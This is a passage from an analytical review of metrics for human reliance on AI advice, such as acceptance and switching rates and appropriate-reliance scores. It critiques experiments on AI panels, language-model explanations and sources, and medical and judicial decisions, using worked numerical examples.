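In the worked example, people choose the AI's answer in 50 of the 70 cases where it is right without advice, and in 58 with format A. The increase is 8 of the 20 remaining cases, so the acceptance rate is 40%. Where the AI is wrong, people choose its answer in 10 of 30 cases without advice and in 12 with format A, which gives 2/20, or 10%. These rates of switching to right and wrong advice match those in the sequential data, so a concurrent experiment with a control group can recover RAIR and RSR, but only as averages. If advice leads three people to adopt the AI's answer and one to abandon it, the comparison shows a net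 change of two and can't identify any of the four people.

*Beyond AI advice* had to use this method for four of its ten data sets, on beer reviews, book reviews, hotel reviews and news headlines. It sets the rate for any individual case to zero if it is negative or above 1, then averages the rates across cases.

This rule can show reliance where there is none. Suppose five people judge each case without the AI and five others judge it with the AI. Each person has an even chance of choosing the AI's answer, and the advice influences nobody. By chance, the group with advice will agree with the AI more often in some cases and less often in others. Setting the negative rates to zero stops these differences from cancelling out, so the average acceptance rate is about 19% instead of 0. Adding up the changes over all cases before dividing would avoid this.

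The hotel-review data are the most vulnerable to the problem because each review had only about five answers in each group. Each beer or book review had about 90, so chance matters much less there. The hotel reviews are only one of ten data sets, so the rule probably has a limited effect on the paper's averages.

The paper also reuses data from other researchers, who asked for an unaided answer long before showing the advice. In one experiment, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of lesions without diagnostic advice, then diagnosed the same clips with it at least two weeks later. After such a gap, people are unlikely to feel committed to their first answer. But doctors don't always give the same diagnosis twice, and without a group that repeats the task unaided, a researcher may mistake ordinary inconsistency for the influence of the AI.

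### Whether asking first changes what people do

These methods would be unnecessary if asking for a first answer did not affect reliance. Tejeda and colleagues compared their two experiments to see whether it does.

| Final accuracy with advice | Concurrent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate AI | 57% | 56% |
| Middle AI | 62% | 61% |
| Most accurate AI | 68% | 65% |

For each version of the AI, Tejeda and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a difference between the designs with how well they fit no difference. All three Bayes factors were below 1, which favours no difference. The researchers conclude that the choice of design does not make an important difference to how people use AI advice.

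This claims more than the accuracy figures support. Formats A and B show that people can reach identical accuracy with very different reliance. Each experiment also had only 20 or 25 people per version of the AI, too few to rule out a gap of a few points. Schoeffer and colleagues applied their framework to the same data and found that people who answered first followed the AI less often, which brought adherence closer to the AI's overall accuracy of 59.1%. They conclude that asking for an answer first improved the level of adherence but reduced the quality of reliance. The claim about quality is doubtful because it rests on the small fall in accuracy, and their formulas for quality don't hold for a task with 16 options.

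Experiments described in earlier sections had mixed results on the effect of answering first. In the re-arrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people who answered first ended up closer to the AI's estimate, the opposite of what we would expect if a first answer made people stubborn. Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance with several forcing formats, one of which had people answer first. In the house-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, transparent models made people worse at correcting one error, but only when they had not first priced the apartments themselves.

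The house-price result matters most for comparing presentation formats. If asking for a first answer changed reliance equally with every format, the ranking of the formats would stay the same. With house prices, the effect seems to have differed between formats, so researchers who ran only a sequential experiment would have missed a risk for people who see the model's prediction straight away. Researchers can test for such differences by asking a random half of the participants in each format for a first answer and comparing the final answers of the two halves.

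## Text answers and several pieces of advice at once

All the metrics so far compare a person's answer with a single answer from an AI. When several AIs give advice and disagree, researchers have to decide which of them a person must match to count as relying on AI. When a language model replies in prose, they also have to decide what counts as a match.

### Which AI counts

Suppose the advice in the worked example is now the majority verdict of three AIs. The three agree in 60 of the 100 cases and split two to one in the other 40. People's first answers still differ from the majority in 40 cases, 20 where the AIs agree and 20 where they split. With format A, people switch to the majority's answer in 8 of the 20 cases where the AIs agree and 2 of the 20 where they split. With format B, they switch in 18 and 8 respectively.

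Researchers could measure reliance on the majority, on any of the AIs, or on an AI that is right. The last measure needs two more assumptions. The first is that at least one AI is right in 90 cases, and that people finish with the right answer in 70 of these with format A and 75 with format B. The second is that at least one AI is right in 28 of the 30 cases where the first answer is wrong.

| Worked example: whose answer counts | Agreement, format A | Agreement, format B | Switching, format A | Switching, format B |
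|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's | 70/100 = 70% | 86/100 = 86% | 10/40 = 25% | 26/40 = 65% |
| Any AI's | 88/100 = 88% | 98/100 = 98% | 8/20 = 40% | 18/20 = 90% |
| A right AI's | 70/90 = 78% | 75/90 = 83% | 8/28 = 29% | 16/28 = 57% |

The gap in agreement between the formats shrinks from 16 points to 10 and then to about 6, even though people behave the same way in every row. When a panel is divided on a two-option task, every answer matches at least one AI, so agreement with any AI is 100% whatever people choose. Agreement with a right AI equals accuracy in the cases where at least one AI is right.

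The majority answer is usually the most informative choice, but using it hides the influence of a dissenting AI. In 8 cases of the example, the person and the majority are both wrong and the third AI is right. If the third AI persuaded the person, a majority-based measure would record the person as abandoning an answer that the majority had confirmed, and RAIR would exclude the case.

### Unanimous and divided panels

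*More Isn't Always Better* measures reliance on the majority. In its first experiment, 260 online workers each judged 50 cases with advice from one, three or five AIs. Each worker predicted one of three things: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater wanted to see a partner again. The AIs were decision trees, simple models that make a prediction by following a series of questions about the case. Each tree was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and the language model GPT-4o put each tree's main reasons into words.

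People gave more accurate final answers with advice from three AIs than from one in the income task (73.7% against 70.6%, p = .012) and the dating task (medians of 68% and 64%, p = .002). The number of AIs had no significant effect in the reoffending task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task. None of the reliance measures changed significantly in the two tasks where accuracy improved. Accuracy may have improved because the majority of three AIs was right more often than a single AI, so following the advice equally often led to more correct answers.

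In the reoffending task, agreement rose from 80% with one AI to 85% with five (p < .05), but switching did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that this was not evidence of greater reliance. The formula that links agreement to switching supports this conclusion, because it implies that the overlap between first answers and the advice rose from about 70% to 75%.

They then compared cases in which the panel agreed with cases in which it was divided. The table shows the results for five AIs.

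| Five AIs | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous: agreement | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Unanimous: switching | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Unanimous: right final answers in disagreements | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Three against two: agreement | 53% | 67% | 61% |
| Three against two: switching | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| Three against two: right final answers in disagreements | 56% | 45% | 38% |

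In the income task, the fall in switching from 88% to 30% is better evidence that consensus influenced people than the fall in agreement from 99% to 53%. The same formula implies that people's first answers already matched the unanimous panel in about 92% of cases and the three-to-two majority in only about 33%, so the gap in agreement would have been larger if everybody had ignored the advice. These rough figures assume that people kept answers the majority confirmed, which is less certain with a divided panel. The evidence from switching is also limited, because the researchers didn't assign consensus at random and the cases differed in other ways.

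The paper concludes that high consensus "fostered overreliance". In the income task, people gave up 80% of their right answers when all five AIs contradicted them. They also corrected 99% of their mistakes when all five AIs gave the right answer. Whether following the consensus was a mistake depends on how often the panel was right when it contradicted people. We can estimate this share, q, from the published averages:

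right final answers in disagreements = q × RAIR + (1 − q) × RSR

For unanimous panels of five, q is about 46% in the income task and 90% or more in the other two. In the income task, the panel was right in about half of the disagreements, so people neither gained nor lost much by following it. In the reoffending and dating tasks, they would have done better to follow it more often. The measured accuracy with panels of three fits this pattern, as unanimous advice made people more accurate in the reoffending and dating tasks (p < .001 for both) and had no significant effect in the income task. The researchers accept that following a consensus improved accuracy, but still call it over-reliance.

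The three-to-two panels did not significantly change accuracy in any task. The researchers attribute this to confusion, and people's confidence fell in the income and reoffending tasks. The same calculation suggests that the majority was right in about two thirds of the disagreements in the reoffending and dating tasks, so mostly keeping their own answers also left people less accurate there than they could have been.

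Some of these figures are based on very few people. In the dating task, RSR averaged 44% when the panel was unanimous, with a standard deviation of 53 points. Shares between 0 and 100% can vary that much only if the average covers no more than nine people, although 32 people did the task with five AIs. The others presumably never gave a right answer that all five AIs contradicted.

In every task with three AIs, RAIR was higher and RSR was lower, by similar amounts, when all three AIs agreed than when they were divided. RAIR + RSR − 1 stayed between −0.09 and 0.11 for both unanimous and divided panels, so people had almost no ability to tell right advice from wrong within either group of cases. But splitting the results by consensus hides any judgement people may have shown by following unanimous panels more often than divided ones. People in the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues similarly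 followed the model more when its confidence was high.

It is also unclear how much of the switching came from social pressure. The researchers correlated switching with how much pressure people felt and how intelligent they thought the AIs were. Only 3 of the 18 correlations were significant, and chance would produce about one. A second experiment gave the three AIs faces, names and a conversational tone, which made no significant difference to accuracy or any reliance measure.

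### Separate verdicts on photographs and data

In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues showed one group only the model's overall verdict and gave the other groups separate verdicts on the photographs and the data, written explanations, or both. The main measure was the share of final answers that were right.

| Advice shown | Without explanations | With explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
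| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 63.9% | 2.1 points |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 66.9% | 3.8 points |

Explanations significantly raised the score (p = .025 in a one-sided test). But the AI was right in 75% of cases, so simply following more of its advice also raises the score:

change in score = 0.75 × change in following right advice − 0.25 × change in following wrong advice

If a format made people follow both right and wrong advice 10 percentage points more often, the score would rise by 5 points. The next table shows the results for right and wrong advice separately.

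| Effect of adding | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% |
| Separate verdicts | 69.8% → 74.7% | 58.1% → 64.2% |

The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = .40). With only a quarter of the advice wrong, the test could have missed a modest difference, so explanations may have helped people judge the advice a little. The case for separate verdicts is weaker. People who saw them followed both right advice (p = .004) and wrong advice (p = .040) more often, and the increase was slightly larger for wrong advice. The 2.2-point rise in the score was not significant. If the AI had been right in only half the cases and people had reacted in the same way, separate verdicts would have lowered the score by 0.6 points, while explanations would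 still have raised it by 1.2.

When the photographs and the data led to the same verdict, showing people the separate verdicts raised the share of right advice they followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, and the share of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. When the two verdicts conflicted, showing them changed neither share by more than one percentage point. The researchers had expected separate verdicts to help most when they conflicted, because people might take the conflict as a warning.

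People seem to have taken agreement between the sources as confirmation, although the overall verdict was right equally often whether or not the sources agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they were not independent. The experiment can't show whether people would have learned to use disagreement if it had predicted mistakes, particularly because participants received no feedback.

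The choice of reference point matters in this experiment too. When the two sources conflict in a two-option task, the overall verdict must match one of them, so someone who rejects the verdict agrees with the other source. Mishra and colleagues count this as overriding the AI, but the person may have trusted the AI's reading of the photographs more than its reading of the data.

### Explanations and sources in a language model's answer

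Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, and many also link to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both features with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The design was concurrent, so each question appeared together with a reply from "Theta", an invented model. The researchers had prepared the replies with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and half of them gave the wrong answer.

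| Measure | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreement with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Agreement with all answers | 72.7% | 80.5% | 70.8% | 78.4% |
| Right final answers | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

The last two rows are calculated from the two above. Explanations increased overall agreement by raising agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources led people to agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones (p = .002 for the difference between the two changes), so overall agreement hardly changed even though sources affected reliance.

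How much more sources improve overall accuracy than explanations do depends on how often the model errs. With half the answers wrong, sources raised accuracy by about 8 points and explanations by about 3. If three quarters of the answers had been right, as in the used-car experiment, and people had reacted in the same way, both would have raised accuracy by about 7 points. A researcher looking only at overall accuracy would then have found no difference between sources, which helped people reject wrong answers, and explanations, which made people accept more answers, both right and wrong.

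Without sources or explanations, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This could happen even if wrong answers were no more persuasive, because many participants probably believed them already. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study answered correctly. If 40% of participants would have been right without help, then by the acceptance-rate formula in the previous section, an answer without sources or explanations would have persuaded about 45% of those who would otherwise have disagreed with it, whether it was right or wrong.

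Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil, for example, answered "yes" but put the country's population at 213 million out of 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answer in 69.7% of cases when its explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent (p = .002). No explanation of a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would have led people to reject right answers too. The result also comes from only three questions, which may have differed in other ways.

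Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the model's answer was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, compared with 24.2% if they saw sources but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to open sources, so part of this difference may be because more careful people opened them more often. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which users of other systems can't assume.

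### Partly right answers and conversations

Kim and colleagues kept the measurement simple by using yes-or-no questions and a single fixed reply. Participants could write a follow-up question but never received a response. When the reply had sources but no explanation, they wrote one for 47.1% of wrong replies and 34.4% of right ones. These questions were a sign of doubt that participants' final answers alone would not have shown.

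In an earlier part of the same research, 16 people could question ChatGPT for as long as they liked. Its first reply was right in 34 of 48 tasks, and people's final answers agreed with it in 33 of these. It was wrong in 13 tasks, and people's final answers agreed with it in 9. But ChatGPT sometimes changed its answer during the conversation. A person who adopted its second answer would count as rejecting the advice if the first reply is the reference point, and as following it if the last reply is.

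In their paper on over-reliance on language models, Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the usual measures don't work well for multi-turn conversations. The judge-advisor design assumes that researchers can separate the person's contribution from the adviser's. But people may ask a language model for ideas before they have an answer of their own, and each reply can influence what they ask next. Researchers could collect a first answer before the conversation starts, but comparing it with the final one would not show which reply changed the person's mind.

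Prose also has no single label to accept or reject, so a person may accept a model's argument but not its recommendation, or the reverse. For writing and programming, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's output ends up in the person's work. One measure they propose is edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another.

These measures have the same weakness as the agreement fraction. Suppose a model's reply contains ten claims, eight right and two wrong.

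| Worked example | Right claims used | Wrong claims used | All claims used |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% |
| Second person | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 80% |

Suppose two people each use 80% of an AI reply that contains two mistakes, but one avoids both mistakes and the other copies them. Researchers can see the difference only if they check each claim and count the right and wrong ones each person used separately. They would also need to know which claims the person would have made anyway, and how much each one matters, since one wrong drug dose can outweigh nine correct statements. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest controlled studies with planted errors, in which researchers at least know in advance where the mistakes are.

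For personal advice and other tasks without a right answer, they propose judging reliance by whether people achieve their goals, if necessary days or weeks later. Someone who relies on the model and doesn't achieve the desired outcome would count as over-relying. This is the outcome-graded reliance that Fok and Weld criticised. Under this measure, someone who took sensible career advice and then lost the job in a recession would have over-relied on the model.

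## Why scores from different experiments cannot be compared directly

Designers can rarely choose a presentation format by comparing published scores, as the April 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis shows. They searched two databases for papers published since 2018 and, from 729 results, kept 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions. Nearly all of these studies collect a first answer and use novices, but their measures vary.

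| Measure | Studies that report it, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 in the review's text, 7 in its appendix |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 5 |

Over-reliance and RAIR are the most common measures after plain accuracy, but only 2 of the 22 studies in the review's list report both. Five of the ten studies that report RAIR share two authors, so its popularity partly reflects one research group's repeated use of it.

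Raees and Papangelis sort the studies by three views of appropriate reliance, which have different names for the same behaviour. Ten studies take the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. Another ten take the "appropriateness" view, which uses RAIR and RSR. The remaining two take the "dominance" view, which is based on whether the AI's influence made the decision better or worse.

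| Pattern | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 011: switched to right advice | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| 000: kept a wrong answer that the AI confirmed | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| 001: left a wrong answer that the AI confirmed | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial under-reliance |

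A person who corrects a mistake by following the AI's advice therefore relies appropriately under the first two views but over-relies under the third. Even researchers who agree on what "over-reliance" means divide by different totals, as described earlier.

### Proposals for a common measure

Raees and Papangelis want researchers to settle on standard metrics, and several other papers from 2026 offer candidates. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, propose a single score:

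appropriate reliance = (011 + 101 + 001 + 111 with increased confidence + 000 with reduced confidence) / all cases

They object that RAIR and RSR each use only part of the data, which makes them less precise, and that neither gives a single figure for comparing systems. They also criticise the ideal decider in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) because they think it rewards following right advice but not rejecting wrong advice. This criticism seems mistaken, because discrimination loss rises when people follow the AI in the wrong cases.

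The proposed score depends heavily on confidence. In the worked example, patterns 011 and 101 total 26 cases with either format. The 60 cases in which the AI confirmed the person's first answer count toward the score only if the person's confidence moved in the right direction. The score could therefore range from 26% to 86% with the same decisions.

Cabitza and colleagues, from the same research group, use the same formula and grade the scores from "insufficient" (below 20%) to "excellent" (60% or more). The two papers report very different scores for what appear to be the same medical experiments. The table applies these grades to the scores from both papers.

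| Experiment | Campagner and colleagues | Cabitza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 28% (poor) | 27% (poor) |
| Spinal X-rays | 46% (good) | 39% (fair) |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 52% (very good) | 17% (insufficient) |
| Endoscopy videos | 51% (very good) | 26%, 30% and 35% in three parts (poor to fair) |

A difference in how the papers treated confidence would explain the gap for the heart traces. The published switching figures imply that the AI confirmed the first diagnosis in about 69% of those cases. If the 17% score counted none of these confirmed cases as appropriate, counting half of them would raise it to about 52%. Researchers without confidence ratings would count half if they assumed that confidence was equally likely to rise or fall. Whatever the cause of the gap, a hospital could adopt or withdraw the system depending on which paper it read.

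Campagner and colleagues also correct the score for chance:

appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − appropriate reliance) / (1 − appropriate reliance expected by chance)

A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The chance model assumes that people's decisions are unrelated to the AI's and that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall. For the MRI scans, the published figures imply a chance level of about 55%, so the observed 28% becomes −0.59. Scores were negative in three of the four experiments. However, a radiologist who was right, saw the AI agree and felt exactly as sure as before counts as a failure, while the chance model assumes that confidence always changes. A negative score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that doctors judged the advice worse than they would have by guessing at random.

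Cabitza and colleagues conclude that disuse is a bigger problem than misuse. When the AI contradicted doctors, they adopted its diagnosis in 28% of cases and kept their own in the rest. But as with the hotel reviews, people who rarely switch keep most of their answers, right or wrong, so the finding partly reflects how seldom these doctors changed their minds.

Other proposals report several measures instead of one score. *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) groups measures into four families: decision quality, use of advice, harm, and learning over time. For the worked example, this would mean reporting the gain over the person or the AI alone, the shortfall from always picking the better answer, and the number of right answers lost after advice. The designer would then decide how much weight to give each one.

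Mikhaylova, Turchi and Malizia (2026), in *How Do We Measure Over-Reliance?*, take a third approach. They write existing measures of over-reliance as probabilities and calculate them on one synthetic data set to show what each one captures. They also add measures for the unwanted effects of attempts to reduce over-reliance. A common notation would at least make it clear when two papers use one name for different quantities, but it would not make their scores comparable, because the experiments differ in ways that change the results.

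### The same behaviour with a better or worse AI

The AI's accuracy on the test cases can affect which format leads to more right answers, because it determines how much RAIR and RSR each contribute to the total. Suppose people keep the same RAIR and RSR as in the worked example (40% and 90% with format A, 80% and 50% with format B), but the AI is right in more or fewer of the 40 disagreements. Each sum in the table adds the number of mistakes people correct to the number of right answers they keep.

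| Worked example: right answers in 40 disagreements | AI right in 30 | AI right in 20 | AI right in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | 12 + 9 = 21 | 8 + 18 = 26 | 4 + 27 = 31 |
| Format B | 24 + 5 = 29 | 16 + 10 = 26 | 8 + 15 = 23 |
| Always follow the AI | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Always keep the first answer | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Format B is better with the strong AI and format A with the weak one, although within each format people respond to right advice the same way whichever AI gives it, and the same is true of wrong advice. The last two rows show how little either format may achieve. With the strong AI, people would get more answers right by following every recommendation than by using their judgement with format B. With the weak AI, format A gives them only one more right answer than ignoring the advice would.

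The point at which two formats are equally good is easy to calculate. If one format has the higher RAIR and the other the higher RSR,

break-even share = difference in RSR / (difference in RSR + difference in RAIR)

This break-even share is the share of disagreements in which the AI must be right for the two to tie. For formats A and B it is 40 / (40 + 40), or 50%. In the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues, showing similar images raised RAIR by 7.9 points and lowered RSR by 9.5, compared with no explanation. If we take both differences at face value, the break-even share is about 55%. The images would then help people whose AI is much more accurate than they are and harm people whose AI is no more accurate than they are.

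Many researchers deliberately include more AI mistakes than users would normally see. In the hotel-review experiment, for example, the AI was wrong on half the reviews instead of about one in seven. Total accuracy in such experiments overstates how well formats that encourage caution would work in use, and understates it for formats that make people more willing to accept advice.

Researchers can partly correct for this because RAIR and RSR are calculated separately. They can multiply each rate by the number of cases it would apply to at the AI's normal accuracy, then add the results. This assumes that people would respond to each piece of advice in the same way if the AI made fewer mistakes. They may not, because Yin and colleagues found that people who had seen a more accurate model followed it more often. The mistakes that researchers select may also be easier or harder to spot than typical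 ones.

Changes in people's behaviour also complicate comparisons between AIs. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, argue that improving an AI's accuracy alone may make over-reliance worse. Suppose an AI is wrong in 30 of 100 cases and people accept 20 of its mistakes. After an upgrade, it is wrong in only 10 cases, but people trust it more and accept 9 of its mistakes. Over-reliance, measured as the share of mistakes accepted, has risen from 67% to 90%. A reader who compared only these rates might reject the upgrade, even though people now accept fewer than half as many mistakes.

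### Few cases for each person

An experiment with hundreds of participants may record very little about each one. Suppose everyone judges 16 cases and the AI is wrong in 4. If people have a 50% chance of being right in each of those 4 before they see the advice, two cases per person count towards RSR on average. About 6% of people would have none. Another 25% would have exactly one, and the RSR for each of them could only be 0% or 100%.

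Even with four cases per person, as in the hotel-review experiment, a person's score depends heavily on chance. Someone who keeps a right answer 70% of the time has a 24% chance of keeping all four and a 35% chance of keeping two or fewer, so the same person could easily seem independent in one session and too deferential in the next. Researchers can still estimate a group's average if they recruit enough people, and the 22 studies in the review had about 309 participants on average. But they need many more cases per person to determine which individuals rely on AI appropriately or which personality traits go with a high RSR.

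Participants with no relevant cases are also not a random group. Those with no cases for RSR were wrong every time the AI was wrong, so excluding them removes some of the weakest participants. The same rule removes strong participants from RAIR, because they made no mistakes that the AI could have corrected.

As the bird experiments showed, researchers also have to choose between pooling all the cases and averaging over people, and this choice can change which format looks better. Suppose an expert and a novice each use two formats, and with each format the AI contradicts six of the expert's right answers and two of the novice's. Pooling gives the expert three times as much weight as the novice, while averaging over people weights them equally, so the two methods can favor different formats if the expert does better with one and the novice with the other.

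| Worked example: right answers kept | Expert | Novice | RSR, all cases pooled | RSR, averaged over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare advice | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 6/8 = 75% | (100% + 0%)/2 = 50% |
| With an explanation | 4 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 5/8 = 63% | (67% + 50%)/2 = 58% |

Advice alone has a higher RSR than advice with an explanation when each case counts equally, but a lower one when each person counts equally. Pooling cases gives experts more weight in RSR, because they start with more right answers, and novices more weight in RAIR, because they start with more wrong ones, so the two pooled rates can describe rather different people. A hospital that wants to know how many right diagnoses its doctors will keep after bad advice needs the pooled figure, provided its staff resemble the participants. It needs the average over people if it wants to know how a typical doctor behaves.

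Campagner and colleagues try to address the problem of small counts by replacing RSR with a measure of "automation bias". It divides the odds that a case is a 100 by the odds that it is a 101. Both odds are calculated over every case in the experiment, so the researchers expect the measure to be more precise than RSR. It is (2/98) / (18/82), or 0.09, for format A and 1 for format B, meaning people using format B lost as many right answers as they kept.

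The extra cases don't make this ratio more precise. Cabitza and colleagues estimate the variance of its logarithm by summing the reciprocals of the four counts. For format A, that is 1/2 + 1/98 + 1/18 + 1/82, or 0.58. Comparing only the 2 lost answers with the 18 kept ones gives 1/2 + 1/18, or 0.56. Nearly all the variance comes from the two lost answers, so adding a thousand confirmed cases would barely reduce it.

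### When only one of two changes is significant

Suppose a new explanation raises RAIR by 10 points and lowers RSR by 8, each with a margin of error of 9.4 points. The rise is significant (p = .04) and the fall is not (p = .10). A researcher might conclude, as with the highlighted hotel reviews, that the explanation helps people accept right advice without making them accept wrong advice.

The data don't support the claim that people judged advice better. People followed right advice 10 points more often and wrong advice 8 points more often. If the two estimates are independent, the 2-point difference between them has a margin of error of about 13 points (p = .77). To claim better judgment, the researcher has to test that difference, as Kim and colleagues did when they compared the effect of sources on right and wrong answers.

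A format may have a significant effect in one study and no significant effect in another only because the second study was smaller. To judge whether the results conflict, readers should compare the two estimates and their margins of error rather than whether each result was significant.

Campagner and colleagues use another shortcut, calling two values significantly different when their 95% intervals don't overlap. If the values are independent and equally precise, the intervals separate only when p is below about .006, so they can overlap even when the difference is significant at the usual .05 level.

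More seriously, their intervals look far too narrow. For specialist radiologists who saw explanations with the advice, the paper gives an appropriate reliance score of 26%, with an interval from 25% to 26%. The whole experiment had 12 radiologists, who each judged 60 scans with explanations. Even if all 720 decisions were independent and counted towards the score, the interval would be about 23% to 29%. The specialists made only some of those decisions, so their interval should be wider. Decisions by the same radiologist are probably not independent, which would widen it further.

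The paper also reports 14 measures for six overlapping groups of radiologists, with and without explanations. That allows 84 comparisons of the two formats, and some would probably look significant by chance. Campagner and colleagues use such comparisons to recommend explanations for some kinds of doctor and plain advice for others. Those recommendations need confirmation in a larger experiment with a main comparison chosen in advance.

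### An answer key that measures something else

Every score described so far depends on knowing the right answer. For a used car or a bird, researchers can usually agree on one. In courts, banks and child protection, they often use a recorded event in place of what the decision-maker cares about. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022) argue in *Under-reliance or misalignment?* that this substitution can make good judgement look like under-reliance.

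One example from the literature is a judge who decides whether to detain a young defendant before trial. Risk tools often rate young people as high-risk because youth is associated with re-arrest. Judges sometimes override these ratings because they also consider how much a young person is to blame. If the defendant is later re-arrested, a researcher who scores decisions against re-arrest will record that the judge rejected correct advice, even though the judge may have been answering a broader question than whether the defendant would be re-arrested.

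Their other main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps social workers decide whether reports of possible child abuse need investigation. It predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Social workers have said they override it partly because they are looking for immediate danger to the child. A child can be in serious danger without entering foster care, or can enter foster care without having been in immediate danger when the report came in.

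A small change to the worked example shows how much such a mismatch could matter. Suppose the answer key is wrong in 6 of the 20 disagreements where it sides with the AI, and people's first answers were right in those cases. Suppose also that people kept all 6 of these answers with format A, but 4 with format B.

| Worked example | Format A, original key | Format A, corrected key | Format B, original key | Format B, corrected key |
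|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 8/20 = 40% | 8/14 = 57% | 16/20 = 80% | 14/14 = 100% |
| RSR | 18/20 = 90% | 24/26 = 92% | 10/20 = 50% | 14/26 = 54% |
| Right final answers | 76 | 82 | 76 | 78 |

The formats tie under the original key, but format A scores higher under the corrected one because it left people freer to reject advice that only seemed right. The correction also lowers the AI's measured accuracy from 70% to 64% and raises people's unaided accuracy from 70% to 76%. A designer who trusted the original key might have spent months trying to reduce apparent under-reliance that was partly people correctly rejecting wrong advice.

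Guerdan and colleagues also point out that records of past decisions contain some outcomes only for people who received a particular decision. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a court can't observe whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released. Researchers who keep only the cases with known outcomes are studying a selected group.

Decisions can also change the outcome. If social workers investigate a family and connect it with support, they may prevent the abuse that the AI predicted. The record then shows no abuse, and the warning looks like a false alarm. The usual formulas would classify their decision to follow the warning as over-reliance on the AI, even though it protected the child.

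These problems affect laboratory experiments less, because researchers can ask participants to predict the same outcome that the answer key records. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict re-arrest and graded them on re-arrest, so the scores are valid for that task. The scores don't measure how well a judge would use the same tool, because a judge has to weigh more than the chance of another arrest.

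This doesn't prove that experts are usually right when they override an AI. A judge may call a prejudice a broader view of the case, and an imperfect record may be better evidence than the judge's own account. Researchers could ask independent experts to review a sample of overrides without telling them what the AI recommended or what happened later. If the experts agree with the person in many cases marked as under-reliance, the answer key probably measures the wrong thing.
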